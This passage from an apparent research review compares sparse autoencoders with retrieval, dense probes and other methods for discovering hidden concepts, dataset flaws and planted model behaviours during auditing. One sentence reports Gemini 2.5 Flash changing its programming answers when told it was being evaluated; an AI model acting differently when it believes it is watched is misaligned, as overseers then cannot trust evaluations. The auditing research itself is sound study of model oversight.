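5. Search again with a′. If texts about music still dominate the results, try a better direction or remove several directions at once. If they have gone, accept the theme and look for the next one.

For example, if a is (3, 4) and u is (1, 0), then a′ is (0, 4). The next search depends only on what remains after the part of the activation along u is removed. This helps the agent find less prominent themes instead of repeatedly describing the most prominent one.

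The researchers tested HARP on 200 summaries of bills from the US Congress (the BILLS dataset) and 200 short passages from Wikipedia (WIKI). They averaged each text's activations over all its tokens and used each method to list the five main concepts. They withheld the few reference concepts that people had already written for each text. They compared HARP with an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about activations, and a Gemma Scope SAE with about 131,000 latents. They ranked the SAE's latents by strength and rarity, using the rule given above, and gave the descriptions of the top ones to a language model that wrote the final list.

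Another language model, GPT-5 mini, gave each list a coverage score from 0 to 5 by comparing it with the passage, and separately graded it against the reference concepts. It was instructed to give no coverage credit for vague entries such as "legal language", which would fit almost any bill. HARP's coverage was 1.9 times the SAE's and 1.6 times the activation oracle's, and HARP scored highest on both datasets under both ways of grading. Redundancy was below about 10% for HARP and the SAE, but for the oracle it was 24% on the bills and 31% on the Wikipedia passages.

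These results don't show which step made the SAE do worse. Balasubramanian and Feizi observe that its descriptions were often generic, which would be a failure of recognition. The averaging may also have hidden some latents. Suppose a latent's value before ReLU is 4 on one token out of ten and −1 on the other nine. Encoding each token and then averaging gives 0.4. Averaging the activations first, as in this test, gives −0.5, which ReLU turns into 0, so the latent is left out of the ranking. Gemma Scope's encoder has a similar threshold. HARP also used averaged activations, but its similarity search has no such cutoff.

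The test has several other limits as evidence about auditing:

- The targets were the main themes of each passage, and the averaging favoured themes that ran all the way through it. An unsuspected problem may be a minor part of a conversation.
- The grades came from a language model. Its scale for the reference concepts was also coarse, with 1 for covering all of them, 0.5 for some and 0 for none, so a list that covered one reference concept out of four scored the same as a list that covered three.
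- HARP's instructions included examples of suitable concepts, such as "Law and Crime", "Education" and "Warfare", and told the agent to stay at that level of generality. The oracle's prompt also specified the type of concept wanted. An auditor may not know how general the answer will be.
- The agent had to return exactly five concepts, even if it could not make a theme disappear from the search results. The test therefore didn't measure whether HARP could tell when it had nothing more to report.

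The researchers also changed the store of activations during the project. At first it contained so few legal documents that no nearby activation captured what a bill was about. Performance recovered after they added a small set of legal documents, none of them from the test. They present this as an advantage of retrieval, since an SAE would need retraining to cover a new subject. The advantage is real, but the researchers had an answer key and knew the test was about legislation. An auditor who didn't know what was missing would have more trouble deciding which documents to add.

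Balasubramanian and Feizi compare an SAE to a lossy database because training compresses a collection of activations and loses some of the information. They conclude that SAEs and activation oracles do not yet extract insights beyond what retrieval can recover from their training data. Their test supports this for the themes of a passage, where retrieval should do well because texts on the same subject tend to have similar activations. A concept that isn't obvious from texts with similar activations would be a harder test.

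### Comparators that also lack labels

In a discovery test, HARP is a fairer comparison for an SAE than a dense probe is, because neither HARP nor the SAE needs labelled examples of the target. If SAEs are valuable because they work without labels, the relevant comparison is with other methods that also work without labels. Each of these comparisons tests a different part of what an SAE is supposed to add.

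| Comparator | What the auditor reads | What a win for the SAE would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | The directions along which activations vary most | A larger, sparse dictionary separates concepts better |
| Clustering | Groups of similar activations | It helps to describe each activation with several concepts at once |
| A partly random SAE | Latents from a dictionary of the same size | Training found something that random directions can't replace |
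| Retrieval | Stored texts with similar activations | The dictionary reveals patterns that are hard to see in the stored examples |

PCA takes little compute and is often the first method a researcher tries. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also uses independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions whose values are as statistically independent as possible. If concepts were independent sources mixed linearly into the activations, ICA would recover them, and a large sparse dictionary would be unnecessary. But PCA and ICA have at most one component per activation dimension, so they can't give every concept its own direction if the model represents more concepts than the activations have dimensions.

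*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) gives an example from a model trained on neutrino detector data. PCA's tenth component captured much the same pattern of signal quality and brightness as the SAE. The SAE had separate latents for two kinds of detector activity, "clean" and "auxiliary", which PCA combined into one direction. An auditor using PCA might have noticed the pattern, but the SAE made its two parts easier to see.

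Comparing a partly random SAE with a fully trained one tests whether training the dictionary made any difference. In one version from Korznikov and colleagues, training could move each latent's direction at most about 37 degrees from its random starting point. Automatic descriptions of 200 latents from each SAE were used to predict which texts would activate those latents, and the accuracy was 0.87 for partly random SAEs and 0.90 for fully trained ones. A description can therefore fit a latent well even if training did little to shape the latent's direction.

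*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* randomises the language model instead. In many settings, SAEs trained on the activations of a model with random weights got description scores similar to those of SAEs trained on the activations of a trained model. A random model has learned nothing, so its SAE latents must reflect patterns in the text that remain after random processing. These latents might still be useful to an auditor who wants to know what the text contains, but a high description score is weak evidence of what the model has learned.

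Korznikov and colleagues still found that trained SAEs were significantly better than the random baselines at detecting concepts with a single latent in 21 of 30 comparisons across two language models. The gap was larger at layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B than at layer 12, the paper's main setting. At layer 19, one kind of trained SAE had an accuracy of 0.813, compared with 0.736 for its best random counterpart. Each result averaged only three training runs, so the experiment could have missed some smaller differences.

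Korznikov and colleagues recommend training three partly random SAEs alongside any new design, on the same data and with the same settings, and comparing them on every measure. In a discovery test, the partly random SAEs should also go through the search and recognition steps. Suppose an auditor finds 2 of 10 hidden concepts by reading 50 latents of a trained SAE, and also finds 2 by reading 50 latents of a partly random one. The test then gives no evidence that training the dictionary helped.

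The other comparators need the same search budget, and the same language model should write all the descriptions. Neither of the two main tests included all the comparators. The ADE20K test had PCA and clustering but no retrieval or random dictionary. The HARP test had only retrieval of these four.

Neither test compared the methods with a person who simply looked at the data. A person could have identified most of the ADE20K classes by looking at the photographs, and the themes of the bills by reading them. The tests hid these concepts from the methods, but the concepts were easy to see, since annotators had been able to label them. The scores therefore measure how well each method extracts visible concepts from activations, but they don't show that an auditor who had the same photographs or passages would have needed the method.

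### A discovered concept may not be a cause

A method can succeed in these tests just by naming a hidden concept, but an auditor usually also wants to know whether the concept affects the model's behaviour. To find relevant latents, researchers often rank them by how closely their activity follows some behaviour. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, show that such a ranking does not, in general, determine how changing a latent will affect the model.

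Suppose two latents always have the same value, but the model's output depends only on the second. Both latents follow the output equally well, so a ranking based on natural texts can't separate them. More texts of the same kind would not help, because the two values would still be identical. Switching off each latent in turn does separate them, because the output changes only when the second is switched off.

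Gemma-2-9B, for example, assigned a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the top-ranked latent barely changed this probability, while switching off the 23rd-ranked latent raised it to 0.403. The researchers chose this example after seeing their overall results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

Their main experiments used four language models, each with an SAE, and compared two ways to predict the effect of switching off a latent. One was a linear probe fitted to the latent's activity on natural prompts. The other used the model's gradient, which measures how quickly the output changes as the activation changes:

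predicted effect = Δ·∇F

Here Δ is the change that switching off the latent makes to the activation, and ∇F is the gradient of the output. Among latents that had some effect, the gradient correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for the probe. The probe did worse partly because it read only the last token. When a latent was active only earlier in the prompt, the probe predicted no effect, which counted as wrong.

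Guo and colleagues still consider activity-based rankings useful for finding candidates, which is all the search step requires. To test whether a candidate causes the behaviour, an auditor can switch the latent off and measure the result. If there are many candidates, the auditor can first estimate their effects from gradients, as SHIFT does.

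## Finding which concepts explain an outcome

An auditor often knows the outcome for every text but not what explains it. For example, they may know which prompts a chatbot refused, which headlines readers clicked or which of two replies a rater chose. These labels let the auditor rank latents by how well they predict the outcome, but somebody still has to recognise which concepts the top latents represent.

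### From latents to tested hypotheses

*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this task called HypotheSAEs. It uses text embeddings, which are vectors that each represent a whole text, instead of activations from a chatbot. The embeddings come from an OpenAI model and have 1,536 numbers each. The researchers then take four steps:

1. They train a TopK SAE on the embeddings, without using the outcome labels.
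2. They select the latents that best predict the outcome. To do this, they fit a regression that minimises (1/N)‖y − Zβ‖² + λ‖β‖₁, where y lists the outcomes of N texts, each row of Z holds the latents' values for one text, and β holds one weight per latent. The penalty sets most weights to zero, and the researchers adjust λ until exactly H latents remain.
3. They show GPT-4o ten texts that activate a latent strongly and ten that activate it weakly, and prompt it for a concept that separates them. They do this three times and keep the description that best sorts 200 other texts. For one latent in a set of news headlines, the result was "mentions being surprised or shocked".
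4. They have GPT-4o mini label held-out texts for each described concept, and test whether these labels predict the outcome.

The dictionaries have only 32 to 4,096 latents because each has to cover the concepts in just one dataset. The researchers trained each SAE without using the outcome, but they chose its size by how well a few of its latents predicted the outcome on validation texts.

Movva and colleagues also prove that an accurate description of a predictive latent must itself be predictive. Let Z be 1 when the latent is active and 0 otherwise, let C be 1 when the text fits the description and 0 otherwise, and let Y be an outcome between 0 and 1. The separation of the latent is

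S(Z) = |E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]|

This is the difference between the average outcomes with and without the latent. S(C) is the same quantity for the description, and the two satisfy

|S(C) − S(Z)| ≤ (1 − min(precision, recall)) / min(Pr[C = 0], Pr[Z = 0])

Precision is the share of texts fitting the description that activate the latent, and recall is the share of texts activating the latent that fit the description. The inequality holds because the latent and the description disagree on a limited share of texts, and no single text can shift an average far when Y is between 0 and 1.

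Suppose a latent has a separation of 0.30, precision and recall are both 0.9, and the latent and the concept are each absent from 90% of texts. The right-hand side is 0.1/0.9, or 0.11, so the description's separation is at least 0.19. If precision and recall fall to 0.8, the guaranteed minimum drops to 0.08. Real effects can be smaller than 0.30; among the significant hypotheses for headlines, the largest separation was 0.26 and the rest were 0.16 or less. The inequality explains why the method can work, but for effects of this size it can't replace the test on held-out texts.

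### Recovering known topics

To test whether the method gives correct answers, the researchers built outcomes with known explanations. They took about 12,000 Wikipedia articles that editors had sorted into 69 topics and gave an article an outcome of 1 if it belonged to any of the five most common topics. The method received the articles and outcomes and had to identify the five topics. The researchers repeated the test with 15 Wikipedia topics and with five topics from about 21,000 bills in the US Congress.

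"Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation" compares HypotheSAEs with three other methods. BERTopic clusters the embeddings, and a language model names the clusters that predict the outcome. NLParam trains a small neural network to predict the outcome, and a language model names its units. HypoGeniC prompts a language model to propose hypotheses from labelled examples, then refines them using examples they mispredict.

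The first number in each cell below is the average F1 between the proposed concepts and the true topics when both are used to sort held-out texts. The second is a language model's rating of how closely their wording matches, with 1 for the same meaning, 0.5 for a related meaning and 0 otherwise.

| Method | Wikipedia, 5 topics | Wikipedia, 15 topics | Bills, 5 topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 0.58 / 0.70 | 0.47 / 0.61 | 0.67 / 0.78 |
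| BERTopic | 0.48 / 0.48 | 0.40 / 0.43 | 0.65 / 0.88 |
| NLParam | 0.15 / 0.30 | 0.16 / 0.34 | 0.32 / 0.50 |
| HypoGeniC | 0.15 / 0.20 | 0.12 / 0.39 | 0.25 / 0.30 |

On the five Wikipedia topics, HypotheSAEs correctly identified episodes of *The Simpsons* and tropical storms. It proposed New York State routes when the topic was roads in the north-eastern United States, and historical battles when the topic was battles since 1800. The storm description got full marks for wording but an F1 of only 0.52, probably because it covered storms everywhere, while the topic covered only those in the Atlantic.

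The test was easier than an audit in some ways. The researchers told every method how many topics to find, and they used the most common topics, which an SAE is most likely to learn. They also used the known topics to adjust the third step. With the default settings, GPT-4o described the Wikipedia latents too narrowly, such as "articles about Napoleon" for a latent that covered European leaders. The researchers showed it a wider range of texts until its descriptions were about as specific as the editors' topics. An auditor also has to choose a level of detail, but has no list of topics to match.

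### Clicks, ratings and speeches

The researchers then turned to three outcomes whose explanations they did not know in advance. The first dataset has about 14,000 pairs of headlines from the website Upworthy, which randomly showed readers different headlines for the same article, and the outcome is which of the two got more clicks. The other two datasets are Yelp restaurant reviews, where the outcome is the star rating, and US Congress speeches, where it is the speaker's party. Each method proposed 20 concepts per dataset. A concept counted as significant if it still predicted the outcome on held-out texts when the other 19 were in the same regression, so a method gained little by proposing similar concepts.

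| Method | Headlines | Yelp | Congress | Total of 60 | Cost and time for Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 | $1.29, 18 minutes |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 | $69.92, 15 hours |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 | $0.19, 3 minutes |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 | $11.02, 10 hours |

NLParam and HypoGeniC need more computation than an SAE because a language model must label the training texts for each candidate concept, while an SAE computes all its latents for a text in one pass that takes little compute. To limit that computation, the researchers gave the two methods at most 20,000 training texts and used the weaker GPT-4o mini to propose HypoGeniC's concepts. All the language models date from 2024, and a current one would probably propose better hypotheses from the same examples.

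A concept can predict an outcome well and still explain it poorly. HypoGeniC predicted the Yelp ratings slightly better than HypotheSAEs, but partly with concepts such as disappointment with the overall dining experience, which nearly restates the rating. HypotheSAEs produced more specific complaints, including food poisoning and dishonest business practices.

Some of the concepts also went beyond earlier research on the same data. A previous study of the speeches had listed 300 phrases typical of one party or the other. HypotheSAEs proposed 100 concepts. Of these, 33 were significant, and 28 remained significant after the researchers accounted for those phrases. For headlines, all 15 significant concepts added information beyond five hypotheses from an earlier study that used a language model.

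The SAE itself seems to have contributed to these results. Peng and colleagues report that using it produced better hypotheses than selecting individual numbers directly from the embeddings, and that human raters found these hypotheses more helpful than the alternatives. A language model writes the descriptions with or without the SAE, so the first comparison helps separate the SAE's contribution from the language model's.

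### Where the signal is lost

Movva and colleagues measured how well they could predict each outcome from the embeddings, from all the latents, from the 20 selected latents, and from the final descriptions. Each drop in performance from one stage to the next points to a different weakness, as separate scores for existence, search and recognition do in a test with hidden labels.

For headlines, the largest loss came from the first step, replacing the embeddings with all the latents, which lowered the AUC by 0.08. The dictionary had lost relevant information, and a larger one did not help, perhaps because there were too few headlines to train it. For Congress, the only loss came from cutting 4,096 latents to 20, which suggests that the speeches contained more than 20 useful concepts. For Yelp, most of the loss came from the descriptions, which lowered the explained share of variation in ratings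 by 0.06.

Another experiment on Yelp shows how much the wording of descriptions matters. The researchers wrote ten descriptions for each of 20 latents and compared the most accurate with the least accurate. The most accurate set explained 76% of the variation in ratings, and the least accurate explained 61%. An accurate description of one latent, about disputes over billing or refunds, explained 10% of the variation by itself. A poor description of the same latent, about the restaurant's attempts to respond to a problem, had no significant connection with ratings, so an auditor who saw only that description would have dismissed a useful latent.

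### Testing every latent

Even if none of 10,000 latents were related to the outcome, testing each at the usual 5% level would flag about 500. Movva and colleagues guard against this by testing only 20 descriptions on new texts, with a significance threshold of 0.05/20, or 0.0025.

Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, worries that researchers who test only a short list of concepts explore too little of their data. Carlson's method, designed for economists with data such as open-ended survey answers, tests every latent of a pretrained SAE. A statistical procedure limits the probability of k or more false discoveries, and the researcher chooses k. Allowing a few false discoveries makes it easier to detect real effects, even with only a few hundred texts.

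A language model describes the latents only after they pass the statistical test. The statistical guarantee covers the latents but not their descriptions, so a real effect can be described wrongly. Carlson therefore scores each description on held-out texts. Carlson also writes new descriptions from the dataset at hand, because ready-made ones are usually poor for texts unlike the SAE's training data.

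A link between a concept and an outcome can also disappear when it differs between groups of texts. Suppose a concept makes a chatbot 10 percentage points more likely to refuse English prompts and 10 points less likely to refuse French ones. With equal numbers of each, the average effect is zero, and a regression that ignores language will miss the concept. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) adapts the selection step of HypotheSAEs so that researchers can account for known differences between texts, such as language. Researchers still have to suspect that language matters, but they can do so without knowing which concept's effect depends on it.

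### Comparing sets of texts

An outcome label can record which of two collections a text came from. The auditor then wants to know how the collections differ, for example how a new chatbot's replies differ from an old one's. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, use an SAE with about 65,000 latents, trained on activations from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They run every text through Llama, even if a person or another model wrote it, and record which latents are active anywhere in the text. They then subtract each latent's frequency in one collection from its frequency in the other and look at the largest differences.

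The first tests of this method used film descriptions of different genres and replies that a model had written in different tones. A language model scored how closely the five latents with the largest differences matched the known answer in meaning, using the same scale of 0, 0.5 and 1. The average scores were 0.75 for genres and 0.8 for tones.

Next, they compared replies from real chatbots. They wrote new descriptions for the 200 latents with the largest differences and had a language model condense them into at most ten hypotheses. Another language model then checked every reply for each proposed quality. The researchers compared the results with those of two methods that did not use an SAE. In both, a language model read pairs of replies, listed the differences and summarised or grouped them.

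The SAE's hypotheses described larger differences on average, and the methods without an SAE used two to eight times as many language-model tokens. The saving was greatest in comparisons of many models, because an SAE has to process each reply only once. The token counts include the new descriptions but not the computation used to train the SAE, which the interpretability company Goodfire had already trained.

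Some of the differences would interest an auditor. Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions 20 percentage points more often than nine other leading models. When the researchers added a message telling Gemini 2.5 Flash that it was being evaluated, its answers to programming problems showed structured thinking 19 points more often. LLaVA-Next, a version of Vicuna-7B trained further to handle images, sometimes inserted "nobody" or "everybody" where the word made no sense, an error few people would have thought to label replies for.

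### Correlations between any two concepts

Jiang and colleagues also searched for pairs of concepts that occur together, with no outcome label at all. If p(i) is the share of texts in which latent i is active and p(i, j) is the share in which latents i and j both are, the strength of the connection is

NPMI(i, j) = log[p(i, j) / (p(i) p(j))] / (−log p(i, j))

The score is 0 for unrelated latents and 1 for latents that always occur together. If two latents are each active in 20 of 1,000 texts and are active together in 10 of them, the score is log(25)/log(100), or 0.70. Many high-scoring pairs are obvious, such as "dog" and "pet", so the researchers kept only pairs whose descriptions had very different meanings.

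To test this, the researchers mixed 10 artificial texts into 990 ordinary ones. The artificial texts included Croatian with many emojis, baseball rules in slang, and conservative economic opinions in an academic tone. The SAE method found pairs for all of these correlations. A language model that read all 1,000 texts found them only sometimes, and its answers changed when the texts were in a different order.

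This test did not limit how much searching was allowed. An SAE with 65,000 latents has over two billion pairs, and the researchers acknowledge that somebody has to look through the top ones. They knew which pairs to look for, but an auditor would have to pick them out from the rest. The researchers also took pairs from real internet comments and other texts, and checked them by relabelling the texts with a language model. The SAE's pairs held up better than those from the language model or a topic model. In the comments, latents for offensive language tended to occur with latents for race, gender and religion.

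### What human feedback rewards

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva and colleagues, 2025) is the audit that found human raters choosing toxic replies. Across seven datasets, a few readable concepts accounted for most of what could be predicted about raters' choices. The method separates the preferences a dataset can measure from those raters express. For example, if both replies in every pair are equally formal, the data can't show whether people prefer formality.

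In the human-feedback study, Reddit users preferred jokes and informal replies, while raters in two other datasets disliked them. A company that combined these datasets would be training on conflicting preferences without knowing it. Users of LMArena, a website where people vote between chatbots' replies, tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. Relabelling the harmful examples improved safety by 37% without reducing general performance. This improvement is stronger evidence than a correlation on held-out texts, because acting on the discovery changed the trained model. It does not show that only an SAE could have made the discovery.

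### Dataset flaws found with latents

The labels in a detection task can also serve as outcome labels. A researcher can ask what else distinguishes the prompts labelled harmful from the others, instead of asking whether a latent detects harmful prompts. Two of the teams that found SAEs worse than dense probes at detection made useful discoveries this way.

In an early version of their harmful-intent experiment, Smith and colleagues found that one of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. When they checked the data, they saw that some of the harmless prompts, from the Alpaca dataset, were questions, while all the harmful ones, from HarmBench, were instructions. A probe could therefore have lowered its loss just by treating questions as safe. The team doubted they would have noticed this with dense probes alone, unless someone had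 read through the prompts.

Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts. One latent separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, but it was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The AI texts were more likely to end with a full stop, and the human texts with a space. The researchers' probes were especially exposed to this flaw because they read only the last token. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses SAE hypothesis generation to find cues of AI writing and reports that they make strong classifiers. Accuracy alone isn't enough to validate these cues because, as the punctuation case shows, it can come from how the texts were collected.

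The third flaw was in the labels. CoLA is a widely used set of English sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent seemed to respond to ungrammatical text, with an AUC of 0.76. Kantamneni and colleagues read the sentences that activated it despite being labelled grammatical, and many looked ungrammatical. They then had three language models judge 1,000 sentences, and the majority verdict disagreed with CoLA's label for 25% of them. When CoLA's creators had native speakers check the labels, the speakers disagreed with 13%.

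The researchers treated the majority verdicts as correct and tested several classifiers against them. Overall, the latent, a probe on 128 latents, the dense probe and CoLA's own labels were about equally accurate. On the sentences that CoLA had apparently mislabelled, the latent did best and the dense probe worst.

This last comparison is weaker evidence of the flaw than it looks, because a classifier is right about a mislabelled sentence exactly when it disagrees with CoLA. A perfect copy of CoLA's labels would score 0% on these sentences, and a coin toss would score 50%. The latent was about as accurate as the others overall, so it must have made more mistakes than they did on correctly labelled sentences. Better evidence for the flaw is that the sentences looked ungrammatical to people who read them.

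### The same flaws found with a dense probe

Kantamneni and colleagues then checked whether a dense probe could have revealed the same problems. For the AI texts, they took the logistic regression trained to recognise ChatGPT's writing and applied it to 2.8 million tokens from the Pile, a large collection of ordinary text. Most of the highest-scoring tokens were punctuation, which pointed to the same flaw. For CoLA, they listed the sentences that the dense probe judged ungrammatical but the labels called grammatical, and most of these had also been mislabelled.

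Neel Nanda suggested the idea as a sanity check, and Kantamneni and Engels were surprised that it worked. They still thought it could fail on some datasets, for instance if the flaw was only the second or third most relevant latent. A dense probe combines all the signals it uses into one score, so its top-scoring texts mainly reveal the strongest signal.

Suppose a probe gives up to 3 points for stiff phrasing and 1 point for a final full stop. Thousands of texts with very stiff phrasing could score 3 or more, while a casual text with a full stop scores 1. Someone reading the 50 highest-scoring texts would notice the phrasing but might not think about the full stops. An SAE can have a separate latent for each, and the full-stop latent would then appear second in the ranking.

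A researcher could improve the dense probe by removing the first signal from the data or the activations, training the probe again and reading the new top texts, much as retrieval can remove one theme before searching for the next. The concern about second and third signals is a prediction, and testing it would require a comparison with this stronger baseline.

The existing comparison also favoured the dense probe because the researchers already knew about the flaws when they looked at its results. A list of punctuation marks is easier to interpret for someone who already suspects punctuation. A fair test would give one group the latents and another the probe's top texts, without telling either group what was wrong. Kantamneni and Engels thought SAEs might do better in such a test under time pressure, because public tools for browsing latents already make the work much easier.

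### What later checks catch

Peng and colleagues' defence of unreliable latents depends on checking each proposed concept directly, and the results from HypotheSAEs support part of it. Of its 60 concepts, 15 failed to reach significance on held-out texts, so the researchers could set them aside even though each came from a latent that looked predictive in training.

A concept can be missing from the list even when the SAE has a latent for it, and the check can't recover a missing concept. How much an unreliable latent adds to this risk depends on the kind of error it makes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 headlines mention surprise, and 60% of those beat their rival headline, compared with 50% of the others.

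| Latent | Separation | Headlines needed for equally strong evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Active on exactly the 100 headlines that mention surprise | 0.10 | 1,000 |
| Misses a third of them | 0.096 | about 1,560 |
| Active on all 100, and on 100 unrelated headlines | 0.05 | 2,250 |

Missing a third of the headlines barely changes the separation, so Peng and colleagues are right that a latent that detects a concept poorly can still give a useful hint. But both kinds of error make the hint harder to distinguish from chance. An auditor with plenty of data would still find the concept, but with only 1,000 headlines, the regression might drop the latent, and later checks wouldn't recover it.

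A bad description can also cause an omission. In the 113-dataset comparison, one latent identified examples connected with Italy almost perfectly (AUC 0.989), but its automatic description was about the names of researchers and scientific authors. If a model treated Italians differently, an auditor might find this latent, test whether researchers' names explained the difference, and get a negative result. The auditor would correctly reject the description but would also miss the real explanation, the connection with Italy.

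It is hard to know how many concepts a list has missed. When Movva and colleagues used their method to generate 100 concepts for the speeches instead of 20, the number of significant ones rose from 15 to 33, so the shorter list had missed many. Only a test with known answers can show how many are still missing. Even on the five Wikipedia topics, three of the method's answers were too broad or too narrow.

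Some false alarms also pass the check. If AI texts end with a full stop more often throughout a dataset, that concept will be significant in the held-out part too. Testing whether it's a real feature of AI writing would require new texts collected in a different way. The check also needs trustworthy labels for the proposed concept, which may not exist for strategic deception.

### Knowledge of a dataset or of a model

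Most of these studies did not apply the SAE to the activations of the system that produced the outcome. HypotheSAEs, for example, uses embeddings from an OpenAI model to explain the choices of readers, diners and politicians. Its results are about texts and people, and don't depend on how a chatbot works internally.

Even when researchers use a model's own latents, they may learn more about the data than about the model. The question-mark latent came from Gemma 2, but it revealed a difference between Alpaca and HarmBench. Smith and colleagues point out that an SAE for one model could be used to clean data for another, and they remark that SAEs had seemed as useful for investigating datasets as for investigating models.

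When the texts are a chatbot's replies, facts about the dataset also describe the chatbot's behaviour. Jiang and colleagues did not need access to Grok-4's activations to learn that it often asks for clarification, so the method works for models whose developers keep the weights private. An auditor may not care whether a discovery comes from inside the model. But the method can only find concepts that leave some trace in the text.

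A pattern found in training data can also lead to a test of the model trained on it. Jiang and colleagues searched 10,000 examples used to train Tulu-3, an open chat model, for connections between prompts and replies. Latents for mathematics, lists and mathematical formatting in the prompts tended to occur with a latent for "hope" in the replies. The matching examples were mathematics problems whose answers included "I hope it is correct". A language model given the same data did not find the connection.

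The researchers then wrote new prompts to see what Tulu-3 had learned. The model used the phrase most often when a problem had several parts and involved a character. It sometimes used the phrase for programming questions with those two features too, though the phrase had come from mathematics problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model built from the same base model, never used it. The researchers used the SAE to decide what to test, but the evidence about Tulu-3 came from its replies to the new prompts.

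These results are good evidence that SAEs can propose concepts that nobody supplied. They are much weaker evidence that reading a model's own activations helps, because the explanation was usually in the texts, where any method could find it. To show that an auditor can learn more from activations than from the texts, a test needs a cause that can't be identified from the texts alone.

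## Tests that plant a hidden cue or behaviour

Researchers can create a cause that the texts don't reveal by training a model to rely on some cue or to behave oddly in some situation. They give the model to an auditor without saying what they changed. The auditor investigates and names a concept, which the researchers score against the planted cue or behaviour. As with hidden labels, the researchers know the right answer, but here it is a fact about the model. They can also choose a behaviour that rarely appears in the texts an auditor would look at first.

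This is a discovery test, so SAEs compete here with other methods that can start without a named concept.

### An artefact hidden in X-rays

The design is older than the current work on language models. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) imagined an engineer who receives an image classifier for knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the X-rays. They wanted to find out whether common ways of explaining a classifier's decisions would reveal the problem.

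The researchers planted one of three artefacts in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs: a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. Each artefact marked a single class. In one case, they pasted a hospital tag onto every hand X-ray of a child who had not reached puberty, then trained a classifier to estimate age groups from the altered images.

A classifier trained this way might still ignore the tag and learn from the bones. To check, the researchers took images without the artefact that the classifier had not assigned to the marked class, and added the artefact:

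reliance score = images that move to the marked class / all images tested

Suppose the classifier assigns 200 untagged X-rays to older age groups. If adding the tag moves 180 of them to the pre-puberty group, the score is 0.90. The researchers counted a classifier as affected if it scored above 0.85, and as clean if it scored below 0.1 for every class and all three artefacts. Without this check, a failure to find the tag could mean either that the interpretability method missed it or that the classifier didn't rely on it.

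They tested three kinds of explanation. A heatmap highlights the parts of an image that most affect the prediction. A concept test called TCAV measures how much the prediction depends on a concept that the user has named. Like a dense probe, it can only test concepts that somebody has thought of. The third kind lists the training images that most influenced the prediction.

For heatmaps, the researchers measured how similar two images looked, on a scale where 1 means identical. These are the results of four heatmap methods for the tag on hand X-rays.

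| Heatmaps compared | What a high value suggests | Three of the methods | Fourth method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected classifier on tagged images, against a map of the tag alone | The method reveals a tag the user knows about | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 |
| Affected against clean classifier, on untagged images | A user who doesn't know about the tag would notice nothing | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 |
| Affected against clean classifier, on tagged images | False alarms are likely | 0.51–0.55 | 0.68 |
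| Clean classifier on tagged images, against a map of the tag alone | The method highlights the tag even when the classifier ignores it | 0.46–0.56 | 0.61 |

The heatmaps highlighted the tag when the classifier relied on it, but they also highlighted it a good deal when the classifier did not, so a user who trusted them could easily have wrongly concluded that it did. The fourth method was the best at showing a known tag and also the most prone to false alarms.

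Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the second row that heatmaps would not alert a user who didn't know about the tag. The numbers support this less clearly than the researchers suggest. By their own rule of thumb, a similarity of 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, so three of the methods did produce different heatmaps for the affected classifier and the clean one. But a user would have no clean classifier for comparison, and a heatmap of an untagged X-ray can't point to the tag.

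TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them by name, and it raised fewer false alarms. It had trouble detecting the blur even when they tested for it by name. When they tested only other concepts, the results for affected and clean classifiers were statistically indistinguishable.

The researchers also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants saw a dog-breed classifier's predictions, with or without explanations, and indicated whether they would recommend the classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only one of the two groups received a warning about possible artefacts. The table gives the median ratings.

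| Explanation | Clean classifier, no warning | Affected classifier, no warning | Affected classifier, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, heatmaps and TCAV made people less enthusiastic about the affected classifier, but none of the explanations led them to reject it. They rejected it only when TCAV came with a warning. Influential images lowered the ratings of the clean and affected classifiers equally, so the images did not help people tell the two apart.

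### Differences that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues argued in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) that these similarity measures were hard to interpret and could not compare different kinds of explanation. When they replaced the heatmaps with pure noise, the measure in the first row of the heatmap table was still 0.965, compared with 1.000 for ideal heatmaps.

They proposed a different measure. For each artefact, they trained 100 affected and 100 clean image classifiers on pictures of simple shapes. They then trained a separate classifier to tell which group an explanation came from, using explanations from 70 of each, and tested it on explanations from the remaining 30 of each. An accuracy of 0.5 would mean the explanations contained no usable information about the artefact.

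The second classifier's accuracy was above 0.5 for every kind of explanation. On one set of images, it ranged from 0.71 to 0.89. On the other set, it was 0.99 or 1.00 for heatmaps, even though many of them looked unremarkable. From one of these heatmaps, the classifier could almost always recognise an affected model, although the image had no artefact and belonged to an unmarked class.

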